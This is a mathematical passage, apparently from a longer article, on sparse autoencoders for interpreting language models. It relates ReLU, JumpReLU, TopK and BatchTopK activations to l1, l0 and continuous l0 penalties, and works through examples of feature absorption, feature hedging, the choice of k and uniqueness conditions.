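Let ψ(u) be the maximum value. For any fixed v, the expression is linear in u plus a constant, so its graph is a plane. At each u, ψ equals the height of the highest plane, so ψ is convex. That plane touches ψ at u and lies on or below it everywhere else. Its slope is v, the output of the operator, and is called a subgradient of ψ at u. Where ψ is smooth, the only subgradient is the gradient, and at a kink there are many.

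A proximal operator returns a subgradient of the same convex function at every input. *A Characterization of Proximity Operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) proves that, conversely, if f(u) is a subgradient at every u of some convex function ψ (lower semicontinuous, a technical condition), then f is the proximal operator of some penalty, convex or not. For a function of a single number, the condition on f means that f never decreases.

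Shifted ReLU and JumpReLU both pass the test. For JumpReLU, ψ is zero up to the threshold θ and ½(u² − θ²) beyond it, so its slope jumps from 0 to θ at the threshold. For TopK, ψ is half the sum of the squares of the k largest positive entries. This function is convex because it is the maximum of convex functions, one for each choice of k coordinates, and its gradient is TopK's output.

The test is more useful for functions that were not derived from a penalty. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed activation function with a learned ratio of two polynomials, followed by a ReLU. The resulting function can decrease. When they start from a trained JumpReLU SAE, they first rescale each latent so that its pre-activation is zero at the threshold and its output jumps to 1 there. With both scale parameters set to 1, their starting formula then rises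 to about 4.5 at a pre-activation of 0.04 and falls to 2.0 at 0.5. Because it decreases, no penalty yields it. Fitting and training then change the coefficients, so the learned function is the one to test, and a plot over the range of actual pre-activations is enough.

### When the penalty can be convex

Jean-Jacques Moreau proved earlier that a proximal operator belongs to a convex penalty exactly when two outputs are never further apart than their inputs. For a function of one number, the slope must stay between 0 and 1.

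In *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities*, Combettes and Pesquet (2018) used the one-dimensional version to show that many standard activation functions, including ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, are proximal operators of convex penalties. They also require the function to send 0 to 0, which puts a minimum of the penalty at zero. A ReLU latent with a bias of 0.3 breaks only this requirement, since it sends a correlation of 0 to 0.3. Its penalty on nonnegative codes, −0.3v, is convex but has no minimum, because the positive bias creates a reward that grows with activity.

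JumpReLU fails Moreau's condition at its jump. With θ = 0.7, the inputs 0.69 and 0.71 differ by 0.02, but their outputs, 0 and 0.71, differ by 0.71. TopK fails it wherever two latents swap ranks. With k = 1, the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are almost equal, but their outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). So neither function can be the proximal operator of a convex penalty. With a fixed dictionary, sparse coding with an l1 penalty is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global. There is no such guarantee with an l0 penalty or a limit of k active latents.

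Gribonval and Nikolova also show that if f stretches distances by at most a factor L, then adding ½(1 − 1/L)‖v‖² to its penalty makes the penalty convex, so L limits how nonconvex the penalty can be. Their example is a soft threshold multiplied by a constant. The nonnegative version is a ReLU latent whose encoder weights are twice as long as its atom. For a correlation of c, the latent outputs 2·max(c − λ, 0). As a function of c, this is the proximal operator of λv − ¼v², which isn't convex.

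The step-size calculation in the previous section gave the same latent a plain l1 penalty because it took 2c rather than c as the operator's input. Both descriptions are correct, but only the one with an explicit step size refers to the sparse coding problem. The other absorbs the step size into the penalty.

### TopK without its ReLU

For vectors, "never decreases" becomes a condition on pairs of inputs. If f is a proximal operator, then for any inputs u and w

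(u − w)ᵀ(f(u) − f(w)) ≥ 0

TopK without its ReLU violates this condition. With k = 1, the inputs (−3, −1) and (−1, −3) give the outputs (0, −1) and (−1, 0), because TopK keeps the larger entry, −1, in each. The inputs differ by (−2, 2) and the outputs by (1, −1), so the inner product of these differences is −4.

The contradiction is also easy to see directly. Half the squared distance from (−3, −1) to its own output is 4.5, but to the other output it is only 2.5. The same is true of (−1, −3). If a penalty R gave both outputs, these two inequalities would have to hold:

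4.5 + R(0, −1) ≤ 2.5 + R(−1, 0)

4.5 + R(−1, 0) ≤ 2.5 + R(0, −1)

Adding the inequalities gives 9 ≤ 5 for any R, which is a contradiction. With the ReLU, both outputs are (0, 0) and the contradiction disappears. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines TopK with the ReLU.

The missing ReLU only matters for inputs with fewer than k positive pre-activations, which are rare when k is small, as Zhu and colleagues also note. The theorem still applies to all other inputs, because it allows a function restricted to part of its inputs. Inputs with too few positive pre-activations are probably more common when k is large, when many encoder biases are negative, or when most latents have died. One of the TopK SAEs that Yin and colleagues evaluate has k = 640 and 4,096 latents, of which only 23% were ever active on the evaluation data. That leaves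 roughly 950 latents from which to select 640 for every token. Counting the tokens with fewer than k positive pre-activations would show whether the ReLU makes a difference in this SAE.

The condition on pairs can rule a function out but can't prove that a vector function has a penalty. Suppose a designer lets latent 1 inhibit latent 2 but not the reverse:

f(u) = (u₁, u₂ − 0.5u₁)

This function satisfies the inequality for every pair of inputs, but no penalty yields it. Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem requires the matrix of derivatives of f to be symmetric, with no negative eigenvalues, wherever f is smooth. Here the matrix is not symmetric, because changing u₁ affects the second output while changing u₂ has no effect on the first.

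They used this symmetry to show that "social" shrinkage rules from signal processing, which shrink each coefficient according to the size of its neighbours, have a penalty only if the neighbourhoods are separate groups. If an SAE switched latents on or off according to the activity of overlapping groups, its activation would lack a penalty for the same reason.

### Which part of the penalty is fixed

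A penalty R affects an activation function only through comparisons between possible outputs. Adding a constant to R changes none of these comparisons, so the activation function cannot determine that constant. How much else it determines about R depends on which values it outputs.

Suppose a latent outputs v for exactly one input u, and R is smooth near v. The derivative of the objective must be zero at v, which gives

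R′(v) = u − v

The slope of the penalty R at an output v is the amount by which the activation function shrank the input to produce v. ReLU(x − λ) shrinks every active input by λ, so R has slope λ everywhere above zero and must equal λv plus a constant.

ReLU's penalty R is also determined at negative values. ReLU maps −100 to 0 rather than −1, so R(−1) must exceed R(0) by at least ½·100² − ½·99² = 99.5. More negative inputs raise this bound without limit, so R(−1) must be infinite. ReLU's penalty is therefore unique up to an additive constant, provided that pre-activations can be arbitrarily negative.

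JumpReLU outputs zero and everything from θ upwards. It doesn't shrink active inputs, so the penalty is flat above θ. At the threshold, leaving the latent off and switching it on must be equally good, which puts the flat part ½θ² above R(0). No output ever lies between 0 and θ, so in that gap the penalty only has to be high enough never to win. A value z in the gap must lose to the actual output for every input u, and the input that makes this hardest is u = θ. Writing out the comparison with R(0) = 0 gives

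R(z) ≥ θz − ½z²

Anything at or above this curve will do. The table gives three choices for θ = 0.7.

| Penalty | z = 0 | z = 0.2 | z = 0.35 | z = 0.7 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0.12 | 0.184 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| l0 with weight 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| l0, with values between 0 and 0.7 forbidden | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 0.245 | 0.245 |

To check the lowest one, add ½(v − u)² to θv − ½v². The squares of v cancel and leave

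½u² + (θ − u)v, for v between 0 and θ

If u is below θ, this line rises with v, so the best v is 0. If u is above θ, the line falls until v reaches θ, and the penalty is flat from there, so the best v is u. These two cases give JumpReLU, as l0 does, and the minimizers differ from those of l0 only at u = θ, where every v from 0 to θ is equally good, rather than just the two endpoints.

Finding the height of the flat part also requires inputs close to the threshold on both sides. If a dataset has no pre-activations between 0.5 and 1.2, as in the previous section's four-entry example, any l0 weight between 0.125 and 0.72 fits the outputs equally well. Gribonval and Nikolova give a similar example, in which the constant can differ on the two sides of a gap in the set of inputs.

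TopK has some freedom too. Its penalty must be constant on nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries, but codes with more entries don't need an infinite penalty. For k = 1, the sum of the products vᵢvⱼ over all pairs of latents works just as well. With two latents, adding v₁v₂ to the squared distance gives

½(v₁ + v₂)² − u₁v₁ − u₂v₂ + ½‖u‖²

For any fixed sum v₁ + v₂, the optimum puts the whole sum on the latent with the larger pre-activation, as TopK does. So a hard limit on the number of active latents and a finite penalty on latents being active together can produce the same activation function.

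### The continuous version of l0

Emmanuel Soubies, Laure Blanc-Féraud and Gilles Aubert introduced the two-sided form of JumpReLU's lowest penalty, for codes of either sign, in *A Continuous Exact l0 penalty (CEL0) for least squares regularized problem* (2015). They wanted a continuous replacement for l0 in problems of the form ½‖x − Dz‖² + R(z), where atoms overlap and simple thresholding no longer gives the answer. *A Unified View of Exact Continuous Penalties for l2-l0 Minimization* later described a class of continuous penalties that keep the best l0 solutions without adding local minima. CEL0 is the lower limit of that class.

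With atoms of length 1, the best l0 codes are also best under CEL0. Hold all latents fixed except one. The squared error contributes ½z² plus linear terms, and CEL0 contributes θz − ½z², so the objective is again a straight line between 0 and θ, and one end is at least as good as any point in the middle. We can therefore move the latents out of this gap one after another without raising the objective, and outside the gap CEL0 and l0 are equal. The best l0 codes have no latents in the gap, because switching off a latent of value z adds ½z² to the error and removes ½θ² from the penalty, which lowers the objective when z is below θ. It follows that a best l0 code is also a best code for every other penalty that JumpReLU allows. Calling JumpReLU's penalty "l0" is therefore harmless when the question is which code is globally best.

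*Relax and Follow* (2026) restates the known result that a code is a local minimum of the l0 problem whenever it is the least-squares fit on its own support, regardless of λ, so the problem has many local minima. With the toy dictionary and θ = 0.7, the code (2, 0.3, 0) reconstructs the activation (2, 0.3) exactly and has an l0 objective of 0.49. Lowering the 0.3 slightly adds error without reducing the penalty, so an algorithm that takes small steps is stuck there, although (2, 0, 0) has an objective of only 0.29. Under CEL0, the objective falls steadily from 0.41 to 0.29 as the second latent goes from 0.3 to 0.

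Soubies and colleagues proved that every local minimum under CEL0 is also one under l0, while some local minima under l0 disappear under CEL0. *Erratum* (Soubies, Blanc-Féraud and Aubert, 2016) replaced a lemma that was wrong for local minima and rewrote the proof of a theorem that depended on it, though the theorem still held.

None of this would change an SAE whose sparsity loss depends only on its own JumpReLU codes, because those codes contain no values in the gap, so CEL0 and l0 assign them the same penalty. The choice between CEL0 and l0 matters to someone who optimizes the codes directly, for example to measure how far an encoder's output is from the best code.

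A published formula for this penalty can have the wrong scale, so it is worth checking before copying. *A Survey on Nonconvex Regularization Based Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery* (Wen, Chu and colleagues, 2018) lists l0 and a continuous penalty as two penalties for the same hard threshold. At λ = 1 that threshold is √2, which requires the continuous penalty to level off at 1, but the survey's formula levels off at 2. Because the survey defines the squared error with a factor of ½, its formula gives a threshold of 2. The formula would be correct without that factor.

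### Reading activations as projections

For ReLU and TopK, the projection account of Hindupur and colleagues agrees completely with the proximal account, as long as any bias counts as part of the input.

JumpReLU doesn't fit so easily. Hindupur and colleagues write it as a sum:

JumpReLU(u) = ReLU(u − θ) + θ·H(u − θ)

Here H is the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. H is also a shifted projection, because its output is whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer to the input plus ½. With θ = 0.7 and u = 1.2, the sum is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2.

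One might hope to find a single set that does the job. A projection leaves every point of its set where it is and outputs nothing else, so the set would have to be JumpReLU's own outputs, namely zero and everything from θ upwards. But projecting onto that set gives a different function:

| Input (θ = 0.7) | JumpReLU | Projection onto JumpReLU's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
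| 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The projection onto {0} ∪ [θ, ∞) becomes nonzero at θ/2, because inputs above θ/2 are closer to θ than to 0. JumpReLU stays at zero until θ because its penalty is a fixed ½θ² for any nonzero output. An indicator function takes only the values zero and infinity, so it can't represent this penalty, and JumpReLU is therefore not the projection onto any set.

The sum still passes Gribonval and Nikolova's test, because adding two functions that never decrease gives a function that never decreases. Above the threshold, their convex functions ψ add up to ½(u − θ)² + θ(u − θ) = ½(u² − θ²), which is JumpReLU's ψ.

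Hindupur and colleagues use their account to describe which inputs activate each latent. For ReLU and JumpReLU, these inputs form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, they form a union of pyramids whose tips meet at the centring bias, because whether a latent is active depends on how it compares with the others. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, and that TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of latents.

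On this view, ReLU and JumpReLU imply the same assumption about the data. The proximal account distinguishes them by the values of active latents, which an l1 penalty shrinks and an l0 penalty leaves unchanged. But the penalty alone doesn't determine the shape of these regions, which also depends on the encoder weights.

### BatchTopK

TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, however complex the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead applies the limit to a whole batch of n activations, keeping the n × k largest pre-activations and setting the rest to zero. In the paper's GPT-2 Small runs, a batch of 4,096 activations and a dictionary of 12,288 latents gave about 50 million pre-activations. With k = 32, BatchTopK kept 131,072 of them.

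With a ReLU included, this is again a projection, here onto the set of nonnegative matrices with at most nk nonzero entries. It acts on the batch's whole code matrix Z rather than on one column at a time. The proof for TopK still applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on whether the numbers come from one token or many.

The vector (2.0, 1.2, 0.5, −0.8) from the previous section and a second token's pre-activations, (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1), form a batch of two. With k = 1, TopK keeps 2.0 from the first token and 0.9 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 2.0 and 1.2, both from the first token, and leaves the second with an empty code. Half the squared distance between the codes and the pre-activations, summed over both tokens, is smaller for BatchTopK by ½(1.2² − 0.9²) = 0.315.

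So during training, a token's code depends on the other tokens in its batch, and no penalty on a single token's code can reproduce this dependence. But within one batch, BatchTopK gives the same codes as JumpReLU with a single threshold shared by all latents and tokens. In the example, any threshold between 0.9 and 1.2 gives the same codes, and these thresholds correspond to l0 weights between 0.405 and 0.72.

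After training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive activation that BatchTopK keeps in each batch, average it over a number of batches, and use the average as a fixed JumpReLU threshold θ. Each token's code then no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch, and the penalty is l0 with weight θ²/2, plus the usual l1 term if the encoder has a bias. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) converts its BatchTopK SAEs in the same way.

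So k sets the l0 weight indirectly. The researcher chooses the average number of active latents, and training determines the penalty for each one. For a JumpReLU SAE, the researcher chooses the penalty coefficient and training determines the average number of active latents, so reaching a given sparsity takes trial and error. Bussmann and colleagues used training-loss coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 to match k = 16, 32 and 64 on GPT-2 Small.

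The flexibility seems to help, since BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at equal average sparsity on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The results were less clear against JumpReLU, which is just as flexible. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better on both models, but on Gemma, replacing the original activations with its reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions less than using JumpReLU's only at k = 16.

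Without a leftover encoder bias, the BatchTopK training rule, like TopK, selects the same latents when the data is rescaled. Fixing the threshold also gives up this property, so an SAE that averaged 32 active latents on its training text may average a different number on text with larger activations.

An ordinary TopK SAE can also run with a fixed threshold. According to Yin and colleagues, the TopK SAEs released with the benchmark SAEBench store one for this purpose, which is the average over tokens of the k-th largest pre-activation. This conversion is rougher because TopK doesn't apply the same threshold to every token. For the two tokens above, the largest pre-activations are 2.0 and 0.9, which average 1.45. A threshold of 1.45 keeps the 2.0 and drops the 0.9, so the second token loses the only latent that TopK kept for it.

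## Comparing the factorizations that the three penalties prefer

So far an encoder has supplied the pre-activations. Now suppose there is no encoder, and we choose the dictionary D and the codes Z freely to minimize squared error plus penalty over a whole dataset. In small examples, the three penalties can favour different factorizations, but they sometimes all favour the same unwanted one.

### Ranking exact fits

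We start with factorizations that reproduce the data exactly, X = DZ, with b = 0 and atoms of length 1, so they differ only in their penalty. The l1 penalty is lowest for the factorization whose codes have the smallest sum, and the l0 penalty is lowest for the one with the fewest nonzero entries in Z. TopK's penalty rules out any factorization that uses more than k latents for some input, and is the same for all the others.

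For a fixed dictionary, the smallest possible l1 penalty of an activation x is the smallest total of nonnegative coefficients that produce x from the atoms. This total equals the gauge at x of the convex hull of the atoms and the origin. The hull is the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and its gauge at x is the factor by which it must be scaled about the origin to just reach x. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues, 2010) uses this equality.

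For the toy dictionary, the shape has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The activation (3.6, 0.8) is four times the point (0.9, 0.2), which lies on the edge between d₁ and d₃. Its gauge is therefore 4, which equals the sum of the entries in the code (3, 0, 1), and the active latents correspond to the two corners of that edge. Inflating the shape never makes it reach an activation outside the cone of the atoms, so the gauge of such an activation is infinite, as *Cardinality-constrained structured data-fitting problems* (2021) points out.

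We can also check the value 4 without drawing anything. The vector y = (1, 0.5) has inner products 1, 0.5 and 1 with the three atoms. None exceeds 1, so for any nonnegative code that reproduces x,

xᵀy = Σ zᵢ dᵢᵀy ≤ Σ zᵢ

Since xᵀy = 4, no code can have a smaller total.

To compare different dictionaries, take the inner product of x = Σ zᵢdᵢ with the unit vector along x. If θᵢ is the angle between atom i and x, this gives

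‖x‖ = Σ zᵢ cos θᵢ

The l1 penalty is therefore ‖x‖ divided by the average cosine between the active atoms and x, weighted by the latents. It is at least ‖x‖, and equals ‖x‖ only if every active atom points along x. *The Ordered Weighted ℓ1 Norm* (2014) gives the limiting case in which every unit vector is an atom and the gauge of x is ‖x‖. For a given x, the l1 penalty thus depends on how closely the active atoms align with x, regardless of their number, whereas the l0 penalty depends only on how many there are.

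### Unlimited atoms

If the dictionary size is unlimited, every activation x can have its own atom, x/‖x‖. Each activation then needs one latent and has an l1 penalty of ‖x‖, which are the lowest possible values. TopK allows this factorization for any k, and at k = 1 it allows only factorizations that use one atom per activation.

*Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008) proved the l1 part for codes of either sign and called such dictionaries trivial, because they only copy the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) worked out the nonnegative case with a bias b. Activations on the same ray from b can share an atom, so the dictionary needs one atom per ray. In one of Dorrell's experiments, the data formed a cross in the plane, and only four of 30 latents became active, one for each arm. As λ goes to zero, the best b under l1 is the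 geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data.

The penalties can therefore disagree about D only when there are fewer atoms than rays, as in real SAEs. But they start to favour one atom per ray well before the dictionary is large enough to copy the data. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes data with three colours and three shapes. With six atoms, one for each colour and each shape, every input needs two active latents, whereas with nine atoms, one for each combination, it needs only one.

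If the six directions are orthogonal and each contributes with size 1, the combined atoms also lower the l1 penalty, from 2 to 1.41. Both penalties are therefore lower for a single "blue square" atom than for separate "blue" and "square" atoms, even if colour and shape are statistically independent. TopK requires the nine combined atoms at k = 1, but either set of atoms satisfies its constraint at k = 2.

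This agreement depends on the sizes being constant. Suppose one input has blue at size 3 and square at size 1, and the dictionary contains all 15 atoms. Using the blue and square atoms takes two latents that sum to 4. Using the blue square atom for the shared part and the blue atom for the remainder also takes two latents, but they sum to only 3.41. The combined atom therefore still lowers the l1 penalty but no longer lowers the l0 penalty.

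### A disagreement

The activation x = (1, 1, 1) has length 1.73. With the coordinate axes as atoms, reproducing x takes three latents of value 1. Two unit atoms on opposite sides of x, each at 60° to it, can also reproduce it, for example (0.90, −0.32, 0.29) and (−0.32, 0.90, 0.29). Their sum points along x and has length 1, so both latents must have the value 1.73.

| Atoms used for (1, 1, 1) | l1 cost | l0 cost | TopK, k = 2 | TopK, k = 3 |
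|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coordinate axes | 3 | 3 | not allowed | allowed |
| Two atoms at 60° to x | 3.46 | 2 | allowed | allowed |

The l1 penalty is lower for the axes, and the l0 penalty is lower for the pair. TopK allows only the pair at k = 2 and allows either at k = 3. The l1 result follows from the cosine formula, because the axes are at 54.7° to x, slightly closer than the pair. If the pair were at less than 54.7°, the l1 penalty would also be lower for the pair.

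A single atom along x would beat both options, with an l1 penalty of 1.73 and an l0 penalty of 1. The comparison matters when the dictionary has no room for that atom. Suppose the dictionary has five atoms, and the data often contain each of the five directions on its own but rarely contain x. If x is rare enough, both penalties are lowest when the atoms lie along the five common directions and x is a combination of them. The two dictionaries are then identical, but the codes for x share no active latents, so comparing only the dictionaries would miss the effect of the penalty.

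### An agreement, and why it is bad news

Now suppose that feature 2 never occurs without feature 1, so the data consist of e₁ = (1, 0) and e₁ + e₂ = (1, 1). One dictionary contains the features that generated the data, e₁ and e₂. Another keeps e₁ but replaces e₂ with the merged atom (e₁ + e₂)/√2. Both dictionaries reproduce e₁ with one latent of value 1, so their penalties can differ only on e₁ + e₂.

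| Atoms | l1 cost of (1, 1) | l0 cost of (1, 1) | TopK, k = 1 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 2 | 2 | not allowed | allowed |
| e₁ and (e₁ + e₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | allowed | allowed |

Both l1 and l0 favour the merged atom. TopK requires it at k = 1 and allows either factorization at k = 2. *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls this effect feature absorption and found it in a small SAE trained with an l1 penalty on artificial data.

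Under l1 the argument extends to any hierarchy. Let latent p (for "dog", say) be active on every input where latent c ("labrador") is active. Take a small amount εz_c away from z_p, and add εd_p to the atom d_c. This leaves the reconstruction as it was:

(z_p − εz_c)d_p + z_c(d_c + εd_p) = z_p d_p + z_c d_c

The new atom has a length of about 1 + ε cos θ, where θ is the angle between d_p and d_c. Bringing it back to length 1 multiplies z_c by the same factor, so the total changes by

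−ε(1 − cos θ)z_c

This is negative unless the two atoms point the same way. The change does not increase the reconstruction error, so a hierarchical pair is never optimal under l1, whatever the value of λ. Dorrell derives the same result from a general optimality condition.

The l0 count, by contrast, stays constant while z_p shrinks and drops by one when z_p reaches zero on some input. If the sizes of the features vary independently, that may almost never happen. The activations that contain both features then fill a wedge instead of a single ray. Under l1, the second atom turns from e₂ towards e₁ until it lies along the edge of the wedge, because turning further would leave some activations outside the cone. Under l0, nearly every activation in the wedge needs two latents for any second atom that keeps the wedge inside the cone, so e₂ ties with infinitely many other directions.

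This would change if feature 2 occurred alone in even one input. The merged dictionary can't reproduce e₂, since e₂ = √2·(merged atom) − e₁ needs a negative latent. Among two-atom dictionaries that fit every input exactly, the one with atoms e₁ and e₂ would then have the lowest penalty under both l1 and l0.

Even when a model's activations are sparse combinations of certain features, the sparsest factorization need not consist of those features. In the hierarchical example it contains a merged atom instead, which a better optimizer would only find more reliably. Minimizing a sparsity penalty favors sparse codes for the inputs that occur. The generating features give the sparsest codes only if they occur in varied enough combinations and the dictionary is too small to give the common combinations their own atoms.

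Whether the merged atom is a mistake depends on its use. It is a good direction for "labrador, and therefore dog", but a researcher who used the "dog" latent to find every input about dogs would miss the ones about labradors.

### Shrinkage

At a finite λ, an exact fit is usually no longer the best choice. Take a single atom that points along x and let a be its latent. The objective is

½(‖x‖ − a)² + λa

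and its minimum over a ≥ 0 is at a = max(‖x‖ − λ, 0). This is the same function as the shifted ReLU, but it is now the exact solution of the sparse coding problem and not the result of one step. Activations shorter than λ have no active latents at all. Dorrell uses this to show that adding an atom to an l1 solution can only help if some activation has a residual longer than λ.

With several active latents, the amount of shrinkage depends on how their atoms overlap. Let D_S contain the active atoms and z_S their latents. Setting the derivative for each active latent to zero gives

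D_Sᵀ(x − D_S z_S) = λ·1

where 1 is a vector of ones. Every active atom must have a correlation of exactly λ with the residual. (Dorrell measured a median of 2.38 in an SAE for GPT-2 Small whose training setting corresponds to a λ of about 2.32.) Solving for the latents gives

z_S = (least-squares values) − λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹1

The L1 penalty shrinks each active latent by λ when the active atoms are orthogonal, and by λ/(1 + c) when there are two active atoms with inner product c. For the activation (3.6, 0.8), d₁ and d₃ have c = 0.6, so with λ = 0.5 each latent shrinks by 0.31 and the code becomes (2.69, 0, 0.69). The two atoms at 60° to (1, 1, 1) are 120° apart, so c = −0.5 and each of their latents shrinks by 2λ. Adding λ back to every active latent therefore would not undo the shrinkage in general.

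Under l0 or TopK, the right-hand side of the condition is zero, so once we know which latents are active, their values are the ordinary least-squares values, provided these are positive.

An l0 penalty reduces accuracy in another way, by dropping whole latents, and this can change the level of detail in the dictionary. *HiPACE* (2026) works through a case with a parent atom v and child directions v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are orthogonal to v and to one another. If the input is the sum of three children with α = 0.5, those children reproduce it exactly, with an l0 penalty of 3λ. The parent alone has a penalty of λ, and half its squared error is 0.375, for a total of 0.375 + λ. This total is lower than 3λ once λ exceeds 0.1875, but using two of the children is slightly better around that point. The parent alone is therefore the best option only when λ is above about 0.194, which corresponds to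 a JumpReLU threshold of 0.62.

Under l1 the same switch happens only when λ reaches about 1.65, and by then shrinkage has reduced the parent's latent from 3 to 1.35. TopK favors the parent at k = 1 and the children at k = 2 and k = 3. So at some settings an l0 penalty can replace a detailed description with a coarse one, while an l1 penalty would keep the detail and shrink the values.

### A weak feature, alone and in company

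Suppose feature 2 has size 0.3 and occurs sometimes alone and sometimes with feature 1, which has size 3. The dictionary consists of e₁ and e₂. The l1 weight is 0.5 and the l0 weight is 0.125, so both penalties have a threshold of 0.5.

| Penalty | Code for (0, 0.3) | Code for (3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| l1, λ = 0.5 | (0, 0) | (2.5, 0) |
| l0, λ = 0.125 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 0.3) | (3, 0) |
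| TopK, k = 2 | (0, 0.3) | (3, 0.3) |

The two thresholds drop the weak feature in both situations, while TopK with k = 1 drops it only when the stronger feature is present. If feature 2 never gets any larger, an atom along e₂ would never be active under either threshold, so there is no reason to include it in the dictionary. With k = 1, the atom is useful because it is active when the stronger feature is absent, but its latent would be inactive on exactly those inputs where the weak feature accompanies a strong one. A researcher could wrongly attribute that inactivity to the language model rather than to TopK.

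A feature without an active latent can still affect the dictionary, because another atom can tilt towards it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) studies an SAE with a single latent and two features, where feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, on a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 1. If both features have size 1 and b = 0, the direction with the lowest squared error has a component along e₂ that is 0.24 times its component along e₁. In the trained latent, this ratio was about a quarter.

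*Feature Hedging* also reports that a larger l1 penalty doesn't fix the problem. The exact solution to the small problem shows why. At λ = 0.5 the ratio rises from 0.24 to 0.28 because activations with both features are longer, so they lose a smaller share of their length to shrinkage and have more influence on the atom's direction.

### When k is wrong

TopK needs a value for k before anyone knows how many features a typical input contains. Errors in the two directions have different effects.

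Suppose two independent features each occur on half of the inputs, so that (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are equally common. Let b = 0 and k = 1, and let the dictionary have two atoms. With the true atoms e₁ and e₂, the code for (1, 1) has to leave out one feature, and the total squared error over the four inputs is 1. If we keep e₂ but replace e₁ with (0.85, 0.53), the error on (1, 0) rises from 0 to 0.28, but the error on (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.11, so the total falls to 0.38. The true dictionary therefore doesn't minimize the error when k = 1, even though two atoms are enough to represent it.

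The opposite error can arise when the two features never occur together but k = 2. The atoms (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) then reproduce both inputs exactly, with latents 2.86 and 2.14 for (1, 0) and the same values swapped for (0, 1). Neither atom resembles a feature, but the TopK penalty is the same for this dictionary as for the true one. The other two penalties are higher for this dictionary, with an l1 penalty per input of 5 instead of 1 and an l0 penalty of 2 instead of 1.

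So a k below the true number of active features forces the atoms to mix features, while a k above it only allows mixing. This fits the results in *Sparse but Wrong*, where artificial inputs contained 11 features on average. With 11 active latents, the SAE recovered every feature. With 18, it learned some mixtures, but many latents were still correct. With 5, the errors affected every latent. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues found that on artificial data with a true sparsity of 4, SAEs captured curved concepts best with k near 4.

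### What the uniqueness theorems assume

Several theorems give conditions under which only one factorization is possible or optimal. In the easier ones, the dictionary is known and only the code has to be shown to be unique.

Nonnegativity alone can make a code unique, but not if some positive combination of atoms adds up to zero. If the dictionary contains an atom and its opposite, for example, raising both latents by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions needs at least 2p + 1 dimensions for every nonnegative code with at most p nonzero entries to be the only nonnegative code for its activation. The toy dictionary has only two dimensions, so it fails even for p = 1, because 2d₃ can also be written as 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂.

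Under l1, the vector y from the gauge calculation can establish that a nonnegative code is the only one with the smallest total. According to *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions* (2013), a code can have this property only if some vector has inner product 1 with every active atom and less than 1 with every inactive one. If the active atoms are also linearly independent, the existence of such a vector is sufficient. For (3.6, 0.8), the inactive atom d₂ has inner product 0.5 with y, so (3, 0, 1) is the only code with total 4.

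For l0 and TopK, the usual condition for a unique code is that the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of linearly dependent atoms, is greater than 2m. No activation then has two different exact codes with at most m nonzero entries each. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so people use substitutes. One substitute requires every inner product between two atoms to be smaller in absolute value than 1/(2m − 1). Bhalla and colleagues use this condition in a theorem about recovering the subspace of a curved concept.

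Large dictionaries cannot meet that requirement for the values of m that SAEs use. The eigenvalue facts that limited the step size also imply that, with n atoms in d dimensions, the squared entries of DᵀD sum to at least n²/d. For 12,288 atoms in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, at least one pair of atoms must therefore have an inner product with absolute value 0.035 or more. The condition fails for any m above 14, however good the dictionary is, and common choices of k start at 16 or 32. The codes may still be unambiguous, but no guarantee covering every possible combination of atoms is available.

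Nelson and colleagues apply the requirement only to combinations of latents that actually occur, and they also cover learned dictionaries. They consider two SAEs with k-sparse codes and a squared error of at most ε on almost every input. For any two inputs, the dictionary must approximately preserve the length of every code that uses only latents active on at least one of them. The sets of active latents must also vary enough that each latent is the only one shared by some two inputs, and each pair of latents is split between some two inputs that share none. The values of the active latents must vary enough to fill a region. Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their codes are nearly the same up to order and sign, and the difference vanishes as ε goes to zero.

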